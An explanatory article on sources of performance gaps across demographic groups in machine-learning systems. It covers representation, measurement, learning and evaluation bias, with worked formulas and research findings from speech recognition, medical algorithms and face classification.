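# Why AI systems work worse for some groups: representation, measurement and evaluation bias

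## Seven places where a performance gap can start

Machine-learning systems learn tasks from examples, and many of them serve some groups of people worse than others. For example, *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognizers on Fair-Speech, a collection of about 26,000 recordings of American speakers from different ethnic groups reading prompted sentences. The most accurate recognizer, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 4.73% of words wrong overall, but 2.79% for white speakers and 8.45% for Black speakers. Differences in vocabulary cannot explain this gap, because the speakers all read the same sentences.

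A performance gap is a difference between groups in how often or how badly a system errs. Here it is 5.7 percentage points, or a factor of three, and these two ways of stating it can lead to different conclusions. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B makes fewer errors on Black speakers than any of the other eight models, yet it has the largest proportional gap between Black and white speakers because its error rate on white speakers is so low. An older model, Wav2Vec2, has a much smaller ratio between its worst- and best-served groups, but it gets 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong.

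The size of a performance gap can also depend on the task. *SONIC-O1* (Radwan, Emmanouilidis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on videos of real conversations. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was fairly stable across perceived racial groups, but its success at locating when an event happened ranged from 19.5% for Black people to 40.9% for Indigenous people.

### How a model learns, in a few terms

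A model meant to detect heart attacks from hospital records uses inputs called features, such as each patient's age, symptoms and test results. The label is the answer the model should give, in this case whether the patient had a heart attack. Developers train the model on one part of the records, the training data, and hold back another part, the test data, to check it on new cases. A benchmark is a shared test set that many teams use to compare their models.

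Loss is the penalty for one prediction: small for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Average-loss training means choosing the model with the lowest average loss over all training examples; its technical name is empirical risk minimization. Group risk is the average loss over one group. If R₁ and R₂ are the risks of two groups, and α₁ and α₂ their shares of the training examples (the allocation), then

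average loss = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂.

Suppose women make up 10% of the records. A change to the model that lowers men's risk by 0.02 and raises women's by 0.15 shifts the average risk by 0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.15 = −0.003. Because the average falls, training that minimizes average loss favors the change.

The true positive rate is the share of real positive cases that the model detects. It can be very low even when overall accuracy is high. If 5 patients in 100 have a heart attack, a model that never predicts one is 95% accurate but has a true positive rate of zero.

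### Suresh and Guttag's framework

The usual explanation for a performance gap is that "the data is biased". Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, find this too vague to act on. Data come out of a long process full of human choices, and some faults have nothing to do with the data. The two MIT researchers therefore follow a system from data collection to daily use and name seven sources of harm along the way:

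- Historical bias: the data describe the world accurately, but the world they describe leads the model to harmful outputs.
- Representation bias: the data behind a model under-represent part of the population, and the model then generalizes poorly to that part.
- Measurement bias: the recorded features or labels are poor stand-ins for what the developers meant, or the way of recording them differs across groups.
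- Aggregation bias: a single model covers groups for which the same input means different things.
- Learning bias: choices about the training itself, such as which quantity to minimize, amplify differences in performance.
- Evaluation bias: the test data or the metric do not reflect the people who will use the system, so a gap goes unseen.
- Deployment bias: people use the system in a way that does not match the problem its builders set out to solve.

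Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, had listed six. Learning bias is the later addition.

A formal version of the framework treats the whole process as a chain of functions. It starts from constructs, which developers would ideally know but nobody observes directly: the relevant facts about a person (X) and the true answer (Y). Developers work instead with recorded versions, X′ and Y′, for a sample of n people from a target population of N.

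| Step | What happens there | Source of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Before any step | X and Y are distributed as the world has made them | Historical bias |
| s | Sampling takes n people from the target population | Representation bias (also possible earlier, in the choice of population) |
| r and t | Measurement turns X into features X′ and Y into labels Y′ | Measurement bias |
| f | Training produces a function from X′ to Y′ | Aggregation bias, learning bias |
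| k | Evaluation scores f on separate data | Evaluation bias |
| h | A person or institution turns the output into a decision | Deployment bias |

Historical bias exists before any function in the chain is applied. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Better measurement does not settle whether that result would have been good, because the answer depends on values.

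Aggregation bias comes from assuming that f, a single mapping from features to labels, holds for everybody. Suresh and Guttag's example comes from research on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. Annotators from the community recognized that some phrases that seemed aggressive were lyrics by a local rapper, which a general model of Twitter would miss.

The last step, h, is outside the developers' control. Courts have used scores that predict whether a defendant will commit another crime to help set the length of sentences, which is a different question. A British case shows that this step matters even when a tool is used for its intended job. UK police forces compare images of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that government-commissioned tests put the system's false positive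 identification rate at 5.5% for Black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the system anyway, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The errors arose at some earlier step, but at h the forces rejected a better f.

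### Why more data fixes one model and not another

Suresh and Guttag motivate these distinctions with a hypothetical example of two colleagues. A medical researcher trains a heart-attack detector on hospital records and finds that it misses more cases in women than in men. She suspects that the training data includes too few women with heart attacks, so she adds more of their records and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. Her co-worker is building a model to predict from résumés who would make a good lab technician, using human ratings of candidates as the labels. The model rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the model's results don't change.

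Both of them changed s, the sampling step in the chain. The detector's fault was in s, but the hiring model's was in t, the step that turns a candidate's real ability into a recorded rating. Suppose the raters mark women half a point below equally able men. The same raters score every woman he adds, so her rating is also half a point too low. With 200 such ratings, the model can roughly estimate how raters score women. With 20,000, it can estimate this precisely, including the half-point penalty, as long as something in a résumé reveals the candidate's sex. Sampling determines how many people go through t but doesn't change how t rates them. The same is true of r if the faulty record is a feature.

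Conversely, better labels do little for a model trained on very few examples from a group. The medical researcher's remedy, collecting data on more women, works only if the records correctly show which women had heart attacks. Suresh and Guttag point out that every remedy that works on s likewise assumes that r and t are sound.

### Learning bias: compression and privacy

The colleagues' story is only an illustration, but there are experiments on learning bias. Suresh and Guttag cited earlier work on making models smaller and on protecting the privacy of people in the training data. Both lines of work suggested that performance drops most for under-represented groups. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports part of this.

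Developers compress models so that they need less computing power or fit on a phone. Pruning deletes some of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or whole layers of them, quantization stores the weights at lower precision, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) pruned half the weights from the main layers of the speech recognizer Whisper-large-v3 and tested it on the Fair-Speech dataset. The share of wrong words rose by 7.89 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.43 for Asian speakers, and did not rise for white speakers. If each error takes five seconds to correct, the gap between Black and Asian speakers grew from 30 to 64 seconds of correction time per minute of speech.

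A system's average error rate can improve while the error rate for the worst-served group rises. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers two at a time from the Whisper component of a larger speech system and retrained the part that connects it to a language model. Removing the first two layers lowered the overall error rate from 21.6% to 21.1% but raised the rate for Black speakers from 27.2% to 28.1%, the only significant rise in any group. After eight layers had been removed, the gap between Black and Asian speakers had grown from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio between their error rates stayed at about two, so whether pruning made the system less fair at that depth depends on whether fairness is measured by the gap or the ratio. Accent gaps on a second collection of recordings did not clearly widen, and each result rests on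 a single training run.

In the smallest Whisper model, by contrast, pruning narrowed the ratio between the error rates of the worst- and best-served groups, because it raised the best-served group's error rate proportionally more. Ginjala and colleagues found that distillation narrowed that ratio in 21 of 27 comparisons but made the overall error rate worse in all 27. They suspect that pruning removes weights that serve rare kinds of speech, but their experiments cannot confirm it. The evidence therefore shows that pruning large speech models did the most damage to the group with the highest error rate, but it is still a guess that this happened because the group was rare in the training data.

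Privacy-preserving training has more theory behind it. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outcomes of the training procedure M,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ,

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The standard way to get there changes each training step. Every example proposes an adjustment to the weights, called a gradient; the algorithm shrinks any gradient above a fixed cap and then adds random noise. A model that has seen little of a group tends to be further off on its members, so their gradients are large and the cap cuts them most.

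Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, derived an upper bound on a group's loss in a small neural network. The part of the bound due to privacy is proportional to 1/(γ · F · Λ), where γ is the group's share of the training data, F is the strength of the feature that identifies the correct answer, divided by the added noise, and Λ measures how much of the group's gradient remains after the cap. Because the group's share is only one of three factors, a rare group with a strong feature can fare better than a common group with a weak one.

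*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026) reports a similar effect in practice. The researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces with and without differential privacy, trained classifiers on the generated images, and tested the classifiers on real photographs. At ε = 10, rarer groups lost more performance on one of two datasets (a correlation of −0.73 between a group's frequency and its performance loss), but the other dataset showed no clear relation. Some common categories did badly, including people in their twenties, and the researchers suggest that attributes visible in only a small part of the face, such as eyeglasses, withstand noise less well. At the stricter setting of ε = 1, the correlation disappeared on the first dataset too, but the classifiers were then close to guessing, so there was little room for one group to lose more than another.

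Results on ordinary classification tasks are similarly mixed. In *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) found that private training lowered overall accuracy on all six of their datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap on four. By a different performance measure, the gap also widened significantly on four datasets, but not the same four. Retuning the training settings for the private model raised accuracy on every dataset but reduced the accuracy gap on only three. Starting from a model already trained on similar data may help more than retuning. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) privately trained chest X-ray models, and those first trained on other chest X-rays performed best in the worst-served subgroup.

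### How far the framework goes

The pruning results show that it can be hard to assign a performance gap to one source in the framework. If pruning hurts Black speakers because Whisper's training data included too few of them, the fault lies partly in s and partly in how developers produced and compressed f. Suresh and Guttag accept that their categories overlap, and they note that a more even sample can also reduce learning bias. A remedy's success therefore does not always identify the cause.

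The framework also covers harms other than performance gaps. An accurate image search can reinforce a stereotype, and a well-tested risk score can do damage when people misuse it, even if the error rate is the same for every group.

A more serious limit is that the chain of functions doesn't show how much each step contributes to an actual gap. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the identical sentences rule out one explanation, but they leave open whether the training audio contained too few Black speakers, whether one mapping from sound to text fits every dialect, and whether the training procedure made an existing difference worse. The framework lists these possible causes, but measuring how much each contributes takes experiments that change one step at a time.

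Suresh and Guttag deliberately left out a table matching each source of bias to a remedy, because it would imply that a complete set of remedies exists and carries over from one application to the next. They want people to work out from the particular case which step went wrong and whether it can be fixed, and they count not deploying the system among the possible answers. Within the single field of speech technology, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 studies and matches remedies at four stages to the sources of bias they address. Such a map is a good place to look for candidate remedies, but looking up "too few women" would not be enough to fix the hiring model.

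## Too few examples: when representation matters and when it does not

The medical researcher fixed her heart-attack detector by adding records of women. Suresh and Guttag describe three reasons a group may have too few examples. First, developers may pick the wrong target population. Data on Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or even Boston 30 years later. Second, the group may be a small part of the right population. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a random sample of 1,000 such adults will include only about 50 of them. Third, the sampling may be uneven. For example, a model of an infectious disease should cover all adults, but hospitals may have data only on people who seemed ill enough to screen. Random sampling would fix the third problem but not the second.

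ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs released in 2009 and widely used to train image classifiers, is the best-known historical case. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) found that, among the images whose country of origin could be identified, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad to find online photographs of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these men "chain mail" and was far less likely to recognize them as bridegrooms than the men in the standard test images.

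Suresh and Guttag treat this as uneven sampling from a target population of all natural images. Shankar and colleagues point instead to later users, who adopted the collection for purposes its creators had not designed it for. That problem is closer to having the wrong target population. Shankar and colleagues also did not retrain the classifier, so they did not show that more Indian photographs would have fixed it. A second classifier, trained on a collection called Open Images, was about equally confident across countries for some labels. They infer that the training data covered those labels better, but the things those labels describe may also look much the same everywhere.

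### Noise, model bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a way to work out whether more examples would help. They imagine drawing many training sets of the same size, training a model on each, and averaging the errors for one group. That average error has three parts:

- Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the recorded features. If two patients have identical records and only one had a heart attack, no model can get both right.
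- Model bias is the error that comes from the difference between the typical prediction across all those training sets and the best possible prediction. A straight line fitted to a curved pattern has model bias however many points there are.
- Variance is the error that comes from predictions scattering around the typical one, because each training set happens to contain different people.

With N, B and V for the three parts, the performance gap between groups 0 and 1 is

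gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces model bias, and better features reduce unequal noise. Better features here means new measurements that distinguish people who look the same in the current records. Chen, Johansson and Sontag prove that if noise differs between the groups, developers can close the gap only by adding new information or by adding model bias or variance, which makes predictions worse than the features allow.

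In their experiment with US census data, too few examples accounted for only part of the gap between men and women. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in false negatives (high earners whom the model missed) by 40%. But when the researchers extended the fitted curves to unlimited data, gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and about 8 points in false positives remained.

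They then looked for the people who accounted for the remaining gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories would help more than additional rows of the same data. On a third dataset, the model predicted book ratings from reviews and had a larger error for female authors. Here, though, the curves suggested that sampling more of the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

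### A scaling law for group risk

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that separates the effect of a group's own examples from the effect of everybody's:

group risk ≈ σ²·n_g^(−p) + τ²·n^(−q) + δ.

Here n_g is the number of training examples from group g and n is the total number. The constants σ² and p describe how much the group's own examples matter and how quickly their benefit fades, and τ² and q do the same for examples from any group. The last term, δ, is the risk that would remain with unlimited data. In Chen, Johansson and Sontag's terms, it is noise plus any remaining model bias.

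A simple case shows why there are two shrinking terms. Suppose pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups but starts at different levels. Examples from both groups help a model estimate the shared rate, but only a group's own examples help it estimate that group's starting level.

Suppose σ² = 1 and p = 1/2, so the own-group term is 1/√n_g, and there are 4,000 examples in total. Group A has a floor of 0.10 and group B has a floor of 0.06. We leave out the middle term, which is the same for both groups if they have the same τ.

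| Examples from A / B | Own-group term, A / B | Risk including floor, A / B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 3,600 | 0.050 / 0.017 | 0.150 / 0.077 | 0.073 |
| 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.022 / 0.022 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.040 |
| 3,690 / 310 | 0.016 / 0.057 | 0.116 / 0.117 | about 0 |

An even split removes the part of the gap caused by A's shortage of examples. The remaining 0.040 is the difference between the floors, and it would still be 0.040 with a hundred times as much data. No allocation changes δ. The last row reaches equality, but mostly by giving group B so few examples that its risk rises by 0.034, while A's falls by only 0.006.

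### How much of the sample should a minority supply?

The same formula gives the allocation with the lowest average risk across the population. Let γ be a group's share of the population. One more example from group g lowers the average risk by roughly p·γσ²·n_g^(−p−1). If that benefit were larger for one group than for another, swapping an example between them would improve the average, so at the best allocation the benefits are equal. Solving for n_g gives

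best share of the sample ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)).

When σ is equal across groups and p = 1, each group's share of the sample should be proportional to √γ. For a 10% minority, √0.1 = 0.316 and √0.9 = 0.949, so the minority should supply 0.316 / (0.316 + 0.949) = 25% of the sample.

This allocation is best for the population as a whole, not just for the minority. With σ² = 1 and 1,000 examples, a proportional split of 100 and 900 gives an average own-group term of 0.1/100 + 0.9/900 = 0.0020, while a split of 250 and 750 gives 0.0016. Training to minimize average loss can favor the majority once the data are fixed, but while developers are still deciding what to collect, minimizing average loss is a reason to over-sample the minority.

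I would not want to read exact quotas off the formula, and neither would Rolf and colleagues.

 

On five real datasets, their fitted curves followed the overall trends, but the groups often needed different exponents and the estimates were unstable. In one trial, they used a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy book reviews to choose each genre's share of a new, larger sample. On average, the chosen shares gave a lower worst-group loss than equal or proportional sampling. But across ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre in a sample of 40,000 ranged from almost zero to 82%.

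The formula also assumes that an extra example never hurts, which was false for the skin-lesion images. Of the 16,965 training images, 7,401 came from a single source and showed only benign lesions. Training without that source made the model better at ranking malignant lesions above benign ones in images from the other sources. Its score rose from 0.890 to 0.905, where 1 is perfect.

### When the balance of groups makes no difference

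Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested allocation on four datasets: handwritten digits colored red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. They took partly trained models and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on new examples. For each pair of groups, they built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size, with one group's share rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

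On the three real-world datasets, the slope of accuracy against a group's share of the training data ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means that raising the group's share from 0 to 100% adds about 14 percentage points of accuracy. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning set included any. The skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training data included none from that source.

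The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. The effect was not consistently related to how rare a group was in the earlier training data, how poorly the model performed on it at the start, or how uneven its labels were.

Alloula and colleagues base their explanation on the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a network converts each input before its last layer makes a decision. If X-rays of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis have similar representations, what the last layer learns from one group also works for the other. If the representations differ, the last layer needs examples from both groups. In the digit task, the model had to tell odd numbers from even ones. Color is irrelevant to that, and changing the share of red digits had almost no effect. But when the groups were digits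 above and below 5, accuracy on either group dropped sharply as its share fell, because training on small digits doesn't teach a model whether 7 is odd.

The researchers also prove a bound. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the two groups' representations, comparing only cases with the same label. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. Take two models that share a representation but have last layers trained on different allocations, with accuracies Acc′ and Acc″ overall and Acc′(a) and Acc″(a) on group a. Then

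|Acc′(a) − Acc″(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|.

If ε is 0.02 and the two models are equally accurate overall, reallocation can change the group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The bound does not show that groups with different representations need balanced data. It can also be very loose. The estimated distance between red and green digits was about 0.085, so the bound would allow a change of 17 points, but accuracy barely changed.

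Most of the support for the hypothesis is therefore a correlation between how distinct a group's representations were and how sensitive the group was to allocation. This correlation also held when the researchers retrained whole models or trained them from scratch, though it ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. In a more direct test, they trained a model to represent the groups more similarly. The distance between the groups' representations fell by about 13%, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.01 to 0.00, a very small change in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

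The most practical test used two large radiology models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Both models' representations separated images by view or procedure more clearly than by the patient's sex or race. As the hypothesis predicts, balancing the fine-tuning data by view or procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race had little effect.

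All the tasks had only two possible answers, most of the experiments fine-tuned an existing model, and the groups were coarse. A comparison of white and non-white patients could hide a non-white group that does need more examples. A model can also have a flat slope and still perform worse for a group at every allocation, in which case the cause must be something other than the group's share of the data. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalized groups.

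### Languages and accents

Speech varies far more between languages than X-rays do between men and women, so a language's share of the training data should matter a great deal. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents speech recognizers for more than 1,600 languages. The largest got an average of 3.1% of characters wrong in languages with more than 50 hours of training recordings and 18.0% in those with less than 10. The shortage seems to matter mainly below 10 hours. The model's error rate was below 10% in 236 of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours and in 841 of the 881 with 10 to 50 hours, but in only 195 of the 546 with less than 10.

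Comparing languages does not isolate the effect of the amount of data, because languages also differ in other ways. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *OWLS* that hours of training data explained only about half of the variation in error rates across 102 languages. Spanish and Italian, whose spelling follows pronunciation closely, often reached low error rates with less data than English or French.

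Adding data within one language is a cleaner test. *WorldSpeech* (2026) fine-tuned a version of Whisper on increasing amounts of speech in 11 languages. Errors fell steadily, fastest over the first 200 hours and more slowly after 500, roughly as a scaling law with diminishing returns would predict. The point at which more data stops helping depends on the model. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that, across six languages, tripling the data from 150 to 450 hours lowered the MMS model's error rate by only 0.7 percentage points. The Phi-4 model improved by an average of 4.4 points in five of the languages by 300 hours but got 5 points worse in Swahili.

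A larger model can also help without any change in allocation. In the *OWLS* experiments, increasing the model from 1 billion to 9 billion weights cut the average word error rate in the 50 languages with the least data from 59% to 45%. But the increase in size could not make up for having almost no data. Translation from Japanese to English, which had one hour of examples, barely improved.

Data from other languages can help too. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured how much in 774 training runs of text models. A formula that counted only a language's own text fitted the models' losses with an R² of 0.70, where 1 is a perfect fit. Including text in other languages raised this to 0.98. Languages that shared a script or a family helped each other most. But each added language also takes up some of the model's capacity. To cover four times as many languages without getting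 worse at any of them, a model would need to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less text per language.

In a small model, the competition can outweigh the help. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compared training Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, a smaller relative of the model with the Fair-Speech gap, on 50 languages together with training it on each language separately. Separate training was better by 2.8 points on average, and only eight languages did better in the joint model. Even the seven languages with fewer than 500 clips did better alone. Rolf and colleagues' formula cannot represent this, because its middle term can only lower a group's risk as other groups' examples are added.

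With accents, a different problem is deciding what to count as an example. Nearly 95% of the accent-labeled English recordings in Common Voice, a public speech collection, are of American or England English. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a wider mix of accents would help with accents absent from the training data. They kept the number of speakers and hours fixed and replaced up to four speakers with speakers who had other accents. This made little difference in English, Spanish or Mandarin.

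More speakers did help. With five hours of English audio, going from 5 speakers to 15 lowered the character error rate on unseen accents from 17.3% to 15.7%. With two and a half hours of Mandarin, the same change lowered it from 60.3% to 39.9%. Adding recordings of a single American speaker, up to 40 hours, kept improving recognition of American speech, but errors on non-native accents stayed around 20%. For unseen accents, n_g should therefore reflect the number of speakers at least as much as the hours of audio. The experiment doesn't show how much a group gains from recordings of its own accent, because Yong and colleagues varied the mix only among accents that were not in the test.

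## Faulty labels and faulty tests: measurement and evaluation bias

Adding examples helps only if their labels are correct. Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 100 people with a disease. Hospital records list 90 of the cases in group A but only 60 in group B, because doctors missed the rest. A model that reproduces the records perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups when developers test it against them, but it actually detects 90% of the cases in group A and 60% in group B.

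Ten times as many records would not help, just as adding more women did not help the hiring model. A separate test set with labels from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem either, and could even make a better model look worse. A model that found all 100 cases in group B would appear to have 40 false positives, and its developers might well go back to the model that finds 60.

Faulty features are easier to catch than faulty labels. Lin and colleagues note that telephone codecs, which compress speech for transmission, degrade women's voices more than men's. If the transcripts in the test set are correct, the resulting mistakes show up as a higher error rate for women.

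### Cost as a stand-in for health

Developers often need a proxy label, a recorded quantity used in place of one they cannot observe directly. To find out whether the proxy is faulty for one group, they need another measure of what the proxy stands for. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a measure when they studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict the patient's medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, the extra-care program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for enrollment.

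The researchers linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients to their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor, so the number of conditions is a proxy label too. But lab results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same scores.

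The algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for the two groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. A more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced this difference in cost.

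They then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

The paper's best-known estimate is larger, with the Black share of automatically identified patients rising from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model would have to predict, so the three retrained models are a better guide to what a new label can do by itself.

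The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The sample, features and training process stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the label.

Doctors did little to correct the algorithm's choices. They could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the program. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

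### Removing people and mislabeling them

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the damage from faulty labels with that from missing examples. In seven datasets, they either removed members of a disadvantaged group or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative. They altered only the data used to develop the models, not the test data. The table gives the gap in true positive rates for five of the datasets, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows how well a classifier could predict a person's group from the other features, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

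| Data and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.998 |
| Adult (income), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), darker skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
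| Folktables (employment), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

For the X-ray model, mislabeling a fifth of the women with disease did more harm than leaving women out of the training data. When trained only on men, the model applied what it had learned to women, and this mostly worked. When trained on the flipped labels, it learned to discount signs of disease in women's X-rays. On the Adult data, removing women mattered only when none were left. With 80% of them removed, the gap was still only 0.09.

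Faulty labels tend to do more harm when the features reveal who belongs to which group. Suppose 80% of people with a certain X-ray pattern have a disease in both groups, but a quarter of the sick people in group B are labelled healthy. The recorded rate is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. If the X-ray also reveals the group, the model learns both rates. If it doesn't, and the groups are the same size, the model can only learn the average and predicts 70% for everyone. A hospital that treats people with a predicted risk above 65% would treat only group A using the first model, but both groups using the second.

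But with a cutoff of 75%, the shared 70% score would exclude everyone. Something like this happened on COMPAS and Folktables, where the flipped labels lowered the true positive rate of both groups, so the small change in the gap between them does not mean the faulty labels were harmless.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report a second test of this explanation. In each of 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a patient attribute, they mislabeled 25% of one group's positive cases, then tested the resulting models on data with the original labels. In the five combinations where a classifier predicted group membership with a score below 0.9, accuracy did not fall significantly. Above 0.9, the mislabeled group lost more accuracy as its members became easier to identify.

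All six combinations above 0.9 were chest X-rays, though, and all five below it were photographs of skin or the back of the eye, so some other difference between these kinds of image could explain part of the result. The 0.9 boundary is also not sharp. Jones and Glocker found no significant loss of accuracy by skin type on Fitzpatrick17k, but on the same dataset Ceccon and colleagues found that flipping 20% of positive labels significantly widened the gap in true positive rates. Overall accuracy can stay high despite missed cases when most people are healthy.

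Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overemphasizes under-representation. That is reasonable for the datasets they used, but they included no speech or language data, where having very little training data for a group clearly matters. Their "unbiased" test sets are also random samples of the original data and keep its labels. If doctors had already missed more disease in women, the starting gap of 0.01 on the X-rays would be as misleading as the perfect score in the 90/60 example.

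They also suggest that when a group's labels are slightly faulty, it may be better to leave the group out. The evidence for this is weak. With 20% of positive labels flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, but the change was larger than its standard deviation in only one of the six. That comparison was by marital status on the Adult data, where removing the group had narrowed the gap even with the original labels.

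### Small groups in large benchmarks

A test with perfect labels can still hide a system's poor performance on a group if it includes few members of that group. In the classic demonstration, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark of faces, so they built a more balanced benchmark from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The three products had error rates of 6.3% to 12.1% overall, but 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

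Picture quality varied between parliaments, but darker-skinned women also had the highest error rates within the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses. The companies did not say what data they had trained on, so the audit could not establish what caused the gap.

Some arithmetic shows how a benchmark like IJB-A could hide such a gap. If a system gets 35% of a group wrong and 1% of everyone else, and the group is 4.4% of the benchmark, the overall error rate is

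0.044 × 35% + 0.956 × 1% = 2.5%.

Reporting results by group solves this only if the test includes enough items from each group. With 100 test items and an error rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or ±6 percentage points. Reducing it to ±2 points takes almost 900 items. A random sample would need nearly 20,000 people to include that many from a group that makes up 4.4% of the population.

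Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023) warn in *Representation in AI Evaluations* against relying on random samples or text scraped from the web. A random sample of Portuguese posts for testing a hate speech detector would be mostly Brazilian. It could easily contain too little text from Angola or Mozambique to measure how well the detector works on posts from those countries, and the test might not account for "bicha" being a slur in Brazil but meaning "queue" in Portugal.

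Audits can lead companies to fix the disparities those audits measure. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the companies in the *Gender Shades* audit later updated their products and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women. *Saving Face* (2020) tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, and found notably larger disparities in Clarifai's gender classifier, the only one of the three that had not faced a public audit before. This fits the idea that public audits led companies to reduce the gaps, but a single company is weak evidence.

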